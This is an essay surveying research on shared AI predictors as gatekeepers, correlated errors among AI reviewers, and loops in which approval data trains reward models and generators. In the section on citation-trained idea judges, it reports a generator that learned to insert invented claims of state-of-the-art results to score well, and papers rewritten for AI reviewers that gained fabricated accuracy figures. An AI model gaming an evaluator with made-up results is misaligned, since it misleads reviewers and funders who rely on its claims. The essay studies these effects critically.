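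A shared predictor can still change who gets in. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, each of which sees a candidate's true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent, a candidate gets a place when their highest score is above the cutoff. With enough firms, this highest score separates strong candidates from weak ones almost perfectly, even if each firm is a poor judge. With a shared score, some strong candidates get no offers. But those who succeed get offers from every firm and can choose their favourite, so on average they are better off than candidates who succeed when errors are independent.

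Independent judgement loses this advantage if extreme errors are too common. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that the market then picks candidates at random. In publishing, this would happen if editors were too often wildly enthusiastic about a manuscript for reasons unrelated to its merits. With many publishers, almost any manuscript could reach such an editor, and its highest score would mostly reflect luck.

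These models also assume that every firm wants the same candidates. Peng and Garg suggest in their first paper that monoculture may do more harm where preferences differ, because it gives less weight to strengths that matter only to some firms. The arts are surely closer to that case, since a poetry press and a crime imprint want different books.

Competition limits the damage if gatekeepers can choose how they judge. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose freely between shared and private rankings, the total value of their choices is at least half of the best achievable total. Losing half would be terrible, but that is the worst case. The guarantee requires that a ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and it can fail completely if rankings are biased enough. The audio drama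 company's predictor doesn't meet this requirement, because it ranks every unfamiliar script below every familiar one, even when the unfamiliar script would do better.

Some gates have no fixed number of places to fill. A studio may make only films whose forecasts clear a profit target, even if that means making fewer films. Other choices aren't exclusive. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. Festivals, radio stations and bookshops can also all pick the same few works. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, because viewers would lose interest in awards shows that always had the same winners. In cases like these, the ten-publisher arithmetic is a better guide than the hiring models.

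### Rejected by every system

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how often all systems fail the same people:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

A value of 1 means that failures coincide only as often as they would by chance. For ten publishers that share a predictor, the value is 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6.

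Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Accuracy was nearly identical, so the usual tests would not have shown the difference. Comparing racial groups would also have left much of it undetected, because failures were concentrated on particular individuals more than on groups.

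They expected models built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, to have the same problem. The results were mixed. In image recognition, the failures of models built this way overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch on the same photographs. So two studios that adapt the same general model will not necessarily reject the same scripts.

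Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial products. In one test, systems from Amazon, Baidu and Google classified 12,000 texts as positive or negative, with error rates of 11%, 15% and 18%. All three were wrong on the same 6.5% of the texts, more than 20 times the roughly 0.3% expected if their errors had been independent. When Amazon's system improved the following year, it correctly classified 78 texts that all three had got wrong, but it also made 78 new errors on texts that the other two were getting wrong.

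Some of the overlap arises because some cases are hard, for human judges as well as models. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two medical models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the doctors' errors overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' shared failures were most common on the darkest skin, while the doctors' overlap was similar for all skin tones.

### How often AI judges make the same mistake

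Gatekeepers who use language models from different companies may not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models and harder questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying.

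Kim and colleagues then had 20 models score résumés for the same jobs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. With 20 different models, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected if five or six firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

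In a second simulation, each firm had one position to fill. By human ratings, the firms hired the worst candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model and the best when each used one of the latest models, even though the latest models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. Better accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, which is a point in favour of predictors.

Baumann and colleagues used reviewing agents based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score 60 conference submissions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The agents' written reviews of a paper were also more alike than those of human reviewers. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, average human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. The people who made the final decisions could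 see the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more, so this isn't a clean comparison of quality.

A monoculture of reviewers can also develop without anyone choosing it. A detector classified 21% of that conference's 75,800 reviews in 2026 as fully AI-generated. Another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, rejected 497 papers because some reviewers had used language models after agreeing not to. If enough reviewers consult the same few models, journals whose review is officially all human may start making the same mistakes as one another.

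### How far human gatekeepers agree

Human gatekeepers often disagree. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge some of the same submissions. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with 23.5% if they had chosen at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). For 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

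Agreement between grant reviewers varies a lot. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement between 0.18 and 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and between 0.38 and 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement on a group of European Union grants, possibly because most of the proposals were strong and got high scores.

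The causes of the disagreement are hard to identify. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most factors linked to disagreement had only small effects. A funder probably can't eliminate disagreement just by choosing its reviewers differently.

These figures help place real gates between the two extremes in the ten-publisher example. The table shows a manuscript's chance of at least one acceptance, assuming that scores follow bell curves and every pair of gates has the same correlation.

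| Correlation between gates' scores | At least one acceptance from ten |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 65% |
| 0.24 (as between two UKRI reviewers) | 52% |
| 0.49 (as between Baumann's two AI reviewers) | 41% |
| 1 (one predictor) | 10% |

A manuscript's chances fall somewhat when a mix of different AI reviewers replaces human reviewers, and fall much further when a single predictor does. The two middle figures come from different material, grant proposals and conference papers, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Some human panels, such as those in Austria, agree with each other at least as much as these AI reviewers do.

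### Novelty and rejected work

Disagreement among gatekeepers is most useful to unusual work, which may need only one enthusiast. Human gatekeepers may be biased against such work, though this is less clear than critics often assume. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

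The second finding is especially convincing because random assignment sent the same proposal to both specialists and outsiders. Random assignment can't show that the penalty for novelty was a mistake, since very novel proposals may really have been less likely to work. The two penalties also affect applicants differently. A proposal that scores poorly because its reviewer knows the field too well may do better with another reviewer, but a dislike of novelty that most evaluators share will hurt it at one funder after another.

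Journals showed the opposite pattern. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, which suggests that editors gave novelty some extra credit. Novel work may also be easier to trust as a finished paper than as a plan, and a paper with an unusual mix of references may not contain a radical idea.

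Many papers rejected by one journal are published by another. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) followed 507 manuscripts submitted to one American journal. The journal rejected 331, and other journals published 243 of them (73%). The papers it accepted had 1.6 times the average citation rate, compared with 1.1 times for articles published elsewhere. The editors therefore had some ability to pick papers that others would cite, although appearing in a better-known journal can itself attract citations.

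Even quick editorial decisions can contain useful information. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that journals distinguished high-impact manuscripts better when editors rejected papers before review than when they decided afterwards. A predictor may therefore not improve on an editor's first look.

If journals shared one predictor but set different thresholds, a paper rejected by one journal could be accepted only by a less selective one. With human reviewers, a more selective journal sometimes accepts a paper that the first journal's reviewers misjudged.

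### The case for predictors

The disagreement among human reviewers is also the best argument for replacing them. If a different committee would reject half of a conference's accepted papers, authors can reasonably complain that careers depend on luck. Nikolic argues in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* that editors' most discretionary decisions, such as rejecting a paper without review, are also the hardest to check. A company can check a predictor by rerunning it on old submissions, or by changing one detail of a submission and seeing whether the score changes. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find in one shared ranking than in the combined effect of many different ones.

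Predictors can also read everything, and may read it more carefully than tired people do. When one AI conference provided AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026, participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and made technical errors of their own. Insiders also overlook people. In the hiring study, an exploring model chose more successful candidates than recruiters had.

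These are good arguments for using a predictor at one gate, but they weaken as more gates adopt the same predictor. Consistency is fair to two authors who submit similar papers to the same journal. But if ten journals use the same predictor, consistency also means that an author whose work it misjudges will get the same wrong answer from all ten.

Training on human scores makes this worse for unusual work, because a model trained on many reviewers mostly learns the judgement they share and not their personal differences. Suppose ten gates each accept 10% of proposals and their reviewers agree as little as UKRI's do. A proposal that is average by the reviewers' shared judgement has a 52% chance of at least one acceptance. A proposal one standard deviation below average, in roughly the bottom sixth, has a 19% chance. If all ten gates instead used a predictor that captured the shared judgement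 perfectly, they would all reject both proposals.

If the shared judgement is right, those extra acceptances mostly go to mediocre work, and using a predictor to remove them is an improvement. But if reviewers share a dislike of novel proposals, a good novel proposal has its best chance with a reviewer who doesn't share it. A predictor would apply the dislike without those exceptions. If its training data contained only reviewers' scores, it could also miss the extra credit that editors seem to give novelty.

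Shared judgement is probably most reliable about weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because two reviewers who would each fund very few applications will often reject the same ones. The result still supports using a shared predictor to remove the weakest proposals and leaving the choice among the best to people who disagree.

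Separate gates also learn more from experience. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. They were more likely to abandon the better option after an unlucky start if everyone saw the same record than if separate groups kept their own. The audio drama company had a 27% chance of such a start with its 25 unfamiliar scripts. If ten companies each tried 25 of their own, the chance that all ten were this unlucky would be about two in a million. Pooling all 250 results in one predictor would lower each company's chance of giving up on unfamiliar scripts by mistake from 27% to 12%, but if one company gave up, all ten would.

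A single system could preserve some of this variety by combining several different models, as Hedden and Raghavan suggest. In their simulations of hiring, a shared system that averaged many independent estimates chose slightly better candidates than separate firms did. In creative work, though, a manuscript that one reader loves and nine dislike would get a poor average. A system that used the highest score instead would let it through. Both methods require someone to keep collecting judgements from readers with different tastes, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that this might defeat the purpose of automating the decision.

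Commercial gatekeepers have a reason to look for good work that a shared predictor misses. A publisher that finds good books its competitors have overlooked can sign them cheaply and keep the profit. Research funders have much less to gain from finding what others overlooked, so a shared predictor could last longer in science than in publishing.

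## Training on approval that predictors have already shaped

Works that get past a gate also become training data for other AI systems. Suppose a record label uses a predictor to choose which songs to release. A streaming service ranks those songs, listeners mostly play the ones near the top, and an AI company trains a reward model on the play counts. If the company then uses the reward model to train a music generator, the label's predictor has influenced what the generator makes. The label could also adopt the new reward model as its next gate.

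### Datasets that cover part of the chain

The clearest case of a reward model being used as a gatekeeper involves images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers trained a reward model on people's feedback about AI-generated images in the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, then used it to select images for another collection, LAION-Aesthetics.

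A third image dataset, JourneyDB, relies directly on people's choices. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Only the enlarged pictures go into JourneyDB. Because the user sees all four together, they can compare them on nearly equal terms, which is rare in approval data.

Husain and Herremans trained their popularity model on streams and likes for AI-generated songs, and suggested that others could use its scores to train generators. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on citations and used it to train a model that proposes research ideas. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, combined conference reviews with later citations to train a model that rates manuscripts.

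| Data | Documented links | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | Approval → reward model → gate | Human-made images |
| JourneyDB | Generator → approval → new dataset | Images that Midjourney was unlikely to make |
| Suno and Udio songs | Approval → predictor | Songs with no streams |
| Tong's citation pairs | Approval → reward model → generator | How many researchers saw each paper |
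| ReviewGuard's papers | Human gate → approval → predictor | What became of most rejected papers |

### Four distortions

Works that a gate rejected are missing from the record, which is the selective labels problem again. If a generator produces a work like these, a reward model can score it only by extrapolating from the works that got through. At the audio drama company, a generator might write an excellent script of the unfamiliar kind, and a reward model trained on the company's results would give it a low score based on 25 old productions.

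Works that did get through may have had very different amounts of exposure. Suppose 10% of readers like each of two stories, but a website shows story A to 10,000 people and story B to 1,000. A collects 1,000 votes and B collects 100. A developer who treats every vote as a win in the Bradley–Terry model will give the two stories scores that differ by

r_A − r_B = ln(1,000/100) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

The model then predicts that readers will prefer A 91% of the time, although the two stories' true scores are equal. Dividing each story's votes by the number of readers who saw it corrects this, since 1,000/10,000 and 100/1,000 are both 10%. But if the website showed a third story to nobody, it has zero votes from zero readers, so the data can't determine its score.

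Unequal exposure does more harm when a dataset records only the winner of each pair, as many do. The gap of 2.3 at least reflects a ratio of ten to one. But if the website always gives stories like A more exposure and the developer records only which story got more votes, stories like A win every time, and the fitted gap keeps growing until something else in the training stops it.

Even with equal exposure, people's tastes depend partly on what they already know. A listener who has heard only three-minute pop songs may find a 20-minute piece tiring and vote against it. Weighting the votes differently won't help, because they are sincere. Whether this is a distortion is debatable, since all taste forms in some environment and nobody knows what people would like in a neutral one. A predictive gate poses a particular problem because its past choices helped create the environment in which those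 tastes formed.

AI can also affect the labels, because language models now write some conference reviews. A model trained on such reviews would partly learn an older model's opinions. It might look more accurate than one trained on human reviews, because AI opinions are more consistent and so easier to predict.

### Judges trained on citations

Tong and colleagues tested whether AI could learn "scientific taste", their term for the ability to recognise and propose ideas with long-term impact. They paired papers from the same subfield and similar dates, and kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. They then trained language models to pick the more cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts, rewarding each correct choice.

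Matching by field and date removes two obvious biases, but the eight-citation rule introduces another. A paper with fewer than eight citations can only appear in these data as a loser. The judge therefore gets no examples of a good paper that its field overlooked, although Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers are cited little at first.

Their best judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The test was easier than choosing between typical papers because the more cited paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

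The judge did about as well on papers from 2025, which came out after those in its training data. It also picked the higher-rated of two conference submissions 88.5% of the time, although it was trained on citations, not review scores. This suggests that reviewers and citing authors reward many of the same things. A funder that combined a citation-trained judge with a review-trained one might therefore get much less than two independent opinions.

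To train the generator, Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge. They gave a language model a highly cited paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. The smaller judge compared every pair of ideas, and training reinforced those that won most often. In 81.5% of test cases, at least two of three other language models rated the largest trained generator's idea as having more potential than one from the same model before training.

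Training the generator against a judge that had never learned from citations gave a figure of 73.0%, so most of the improvement over an even 50% didn't depend on citations. The experiment shows that a reward model can move a generator towards ideas that other models favour, but nobody carried out the ideas, so it doesn't show that they would lead to better research, or even to more citations.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that Tong and colleagues' judge compares papers with different aims, so it may respond to popular topics or to the way authors phrase their results. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then trained a reward model to place each idea, given its goal, in one of five bands by citations per year. The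 lowest band ended at about 0.3 citations a year and the highest began at 40.

The reward model chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time, because the bands were nearly equal in size. But each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the model has few chances to compare different ideas for the same goal. It could still do well by recognising popular goals, so the new design only partly resolves the objection to the earlier one.

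Kale and colleagues used the reward model to train an idea generator on a separate set of papers. Three OpenAI models compared its proposals with the ideas in the original papers and, by majority vote, rated 51.7% of the proposals impactful, up from 30.7% before any training. The share varied widely by evaluator. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, though both rated it higher than the untrained version.

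One published example is a plan for software that detects fake faces. The trained generator's version includes a claim to "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built the system. That version still counted as impactful. Papers rewritten to score well with AI reviewers had similarly gained invented accuracy figures. Kale and colleagues removed results from the ideas they extracted, but the generator still learned to add claims of results.

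### Papers that succeeded after rejection

Approval data can reveal some of a gate's false rejections if rejected works can be published elsewhere. Rasool and colleagues took 10,253 papers that machine-learning conferences had rejected and found later published versions of 2,365 (23%). By December 2025, 211 of these published papers had at least 29 citations. The original reviewers had given about three of the 211 (1.4%) an average score of 7 or more out of 10.

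ReviewGuard gave 7 or more to 9.5% of these papers, or about 20. One was MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text. Its reviewers gave it an average of 5.25, while ReviewGuard gave it 7.7. MMBench later received 1,618 citations. ReviewGuard was much better than the reviewers at identifying such papers, but it still gave about nine in ten less than 7.

Rasool and colleagues first trained ReviewGuard to imitate reviews, then rewarded it for ratings that matched a paper's citations. For the second stage they used only the 5,567 papers that conferences had accepted, and they kept the rejected papers that were later published only for testing. This leaves the usual gap in the training data, but testing on the rejected papers can reveal some of the errors it causes. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with citations across all 2,365 papers.

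No one knows how the other 77% of rejected papers would have done. Some may have appeared under titles that the matching software missed, and others never appeared. A paper may also have improved between submissions, so later success doesn't prove that the first reviewers were wrong. Researchers also cite a benchmark such as MMBench whenever they use it, so its citations are a better measure of adoption than of the quality of its ideas.

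The researchers advise editors to treat the score as an optional flag and not to reject papers because of it. They warn that if a low prediction makes a paper less visible, fewer people will cite it, which will help make the prediction come true. A model trained on the resulting citations would repeat the mistake.

### A preference for the familiar

Raters may favour conventional work even when they see every option on equal terms. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and describe it with a formula:

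reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

The probability comes from a base model, which is a language model before preference training, and it roughly measures how ordinary a text is. If α is above zero, people rate text higher for being ordinary.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, the more probable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can differ in other useful ways. A well-organised answer may be both more typical and easier to follow, so part of α could come from raters rewarding clarity.

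Training can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Developers usually raise the reward while penalising departures from the base model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. Among equally useful answers, the best solution raises each answer's original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If γ is 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If γ is 4, the first joke takes 94%.

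Even a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would have the same bias. But the measured α doesn't show how large γ is in practice, because the HelpSteer test averaged log-probabilities over the words and word fragments in an answer, while the formula uses their total. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that some models produce answers that are more varied than the human data they should match. In some model families, most of the loss of variety occurs when the model learns from example answers, before any preference training.

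Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence of narrow output in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from different companies used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

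Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the study lacked a proper comparison. The study compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But neither team collected human answers, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also give similar answers.

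Time, the original study's main example, was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. A river appeared in 80.5% of their models' metaphors for time. The models do seem to produce similar metaphors on at least one topic, but preference training may not be the cause. The models probably learned from much of the same text, which could also explain the similarity, and neither study separates the two explanations.

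Jiang, Chai and colleagues also compared reward models' scores with 25 human ratings for each answer. The scores matched the average ratings less well where raters disagreed most. Some of that drop is probably statistical, because answers that divide opinion tend to have average ratings near the middle, which makes them harder to rank. The drop still matters for creative work, because many readers may dislike a book that others love.

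### Retraining on people's favourites

The chain becomes a loop when people choose among a generator's outputs and their favourites train the next version. Ferbach and colleagues model this with a generator that offers several works at a time. People are more likely to pick works with a higher reward, according to the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. The next generator then learns to reproduce the picks. When there are very many options, each work's share of the output changes by the rule

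new share = old share × e^r / average of e^r

Works with an above-average value of e^r become more common in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator eventually produces only works with the highest reward it could reach at the start. With very many options, t rounds of this process give the same result as ordinary preference training with a penalty of β = 1/t. Users who save their favourite pictures can therefore train a generator towards their preferences without anyone building a reward model.

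For example, suppose a generator starts by making equal numbers of pop and folk songs. Listeners hear two songs at a time and choose pop two times out of three when the pair contains one of each. The table shows the share of pop in two cases: when the next generator learns only from the listeners' picks, and when half of its training data come from an archive.

| Round | Picks only | Half from an archive with 50% pop | Half from an archive with 90% pop |
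|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 54% | 74% |
| 5 | 86% | 58% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 58% | 92% |

The balanced archive almost stops the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that reusing outside data in every round keeps the generator within a limited distance of those data. But if a record label's gate had already reduced folk to 10% of the archive, training on the archive would do more to remove folk than the listeners did. Human-made data are therefore a good safeguard only if they are more varied than the loop's output.

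The theory assumes that everyone shares one fixed set of preferences and that each generator learns its training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, works with lower rewards disappear, but works that tie for the highest reward keep their relative shares. If people liked a thousand very different songs equally well, all thousand could survive. Typicality bias breaks such ties in favour of the most ordinary work.

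Experiments, mostly on small problems, give the theory some support. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a generator of small photographs produced more and more aeroplanes when simulated users preferred them. When some users made malicious choices, adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the generator.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tests what happens if each generation keeps all the old data and adds to it. With biased selection, a measure of how far unusual values spread still fell from about 2.0 to 0.24. When new data replaced the old, the smallest group disappeared at two of the three sample sizes and almost disappeared at the third. The experiments used simple simulated distributions, but the results suggest that an archive of past work offers little protection if the same filter chooses every addition.

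Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model people's preferences as moving slightly towards whatever the generator now produces, rather than staying fixed. If the generator trains only on people's picks, any distinctive kind of work can take over completely, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the output and people's tastes. It needn't be the kind people would have preferred before the process began.

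Enough outside data changes this, and the system then settles in the same place wherever it starts. The proof doesn't say much about how much is enough. It relies on a limit on how far one round can magnify a difference between two generators:

limit = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ))

Here τ measures how strongly preferences influence people's choices. If tastes stayed fixed, convergence would be guaranteed as long as picks made up less than one divided by this limit of the training data, or about 0.7% for τ = 1. If tastes also change, the requirement is stricter. The guarantee is very cautious. With τ = 0, people choose at random and any amount of outside data would work, but the formula still requires picks to make up less than a sixth of the training data. A developer would have to find the necessary share by experiment.

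*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn from what people write next. The paper hypothesizes that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. It presents the hypothesis in a Bayesian model, in which people and AI update their beliefs from evidence. It also reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions, and describes them as the first real-world evidence of the loop.

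The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also change how a model writes, what people ask it and who uses it, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate these causes. Less diversity doesn't mean more error, since people also converge when they learn something true. People also test many beliefs against experience, which can break the loop, though more easily when the question is whether a recipe works than when it is a matter of taste. The paper leaves open how far exploration would counteract the effect.

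### Remedies and their limits

A company that has logged what it showed to whom can easily weight votes by exposure. Citations can't be weighted this way, because nobody has a record of who saw each paper. The weighting is also unreliable for works that few people saw. If ten people see a story that 10% of all readers would like, there is a 35% chance that none of them votes for it, which makes its measured approval 0%, and a 26% chance that at least two do, which makes it 20% or more. The correction also assumes that the audiences were alike. If a website shows horror stories only to horror fans, the stories' measured approval will be too high even after weighting.

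A website can get better data by showing every new story to a random group of readers before any ranking begins. If 200 readers see each story, two stories that 10% of people like would usually score within a few percentage points of each other. But readers would see some stories they dislike, and a company may be reluctant to lose clicks. Random display also provides no data on stories that the site never accepted. To get that data, the site would have to accept some stories that its predictor would reject.

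AI developers, unlike studios, can pay people to compare any works they choose, including rejected manuscripts, unreleased songs and unusual generated works. This adds works missing from the data and equalises exposure, but the raters bring tastes formed elsewhere. Paid comparisons also can't replace citations, which take years to accumulate and depend on what other researchers do with a paper. Wei and colleagues offer a method for choosing outside data at the lowest cost, but someone must first decide what kinds of variety the data should preserve.

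Collecting many opinions on each work would let a reward model learn how far people disagree. A developer could then train a generator to serve several groups of readers instead of an average reader. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected enough ratings per item (25) to make this possible, but they needed 31,250 ratings to cover just 50 requests. Citations and sales can't provide the same information. A researcher who didn't cite a paper may have disliked it, had no use for it or never heard of it.

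A user can also recover some variety after training by changing the request. With the prompting method in *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary requests and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied. These results suggest that preference training hides some possibilities without erasing them. But prompting can't recover works that were never published and so never entered the base model's training data.

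### What a full test would need

None of these studies measures the whole chain. Tong and colleagues come closest for the last steps, training a reward model on approval and then using it to train a generator, but no predictor had screened their papers. The image datasets were screened by a learned predictor, but Ferbach and colleagues mention them as background and don't compare generators trained with and without that screening.

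A publishing platform that used a predictor could run such a comparison. It would show random samples of the works its predictor had accepted and rejected to random groups of readers. It would then train one reward model on its ordinary records and another on the results from these groups, weighted to represent all submissions, and use each to train a copy of the same generator. Differences between the two generators' output would show the combined effect of the gate and the ranking. Any narrowing in both would have to come from something else, such as readers' existing tastes or the training method.
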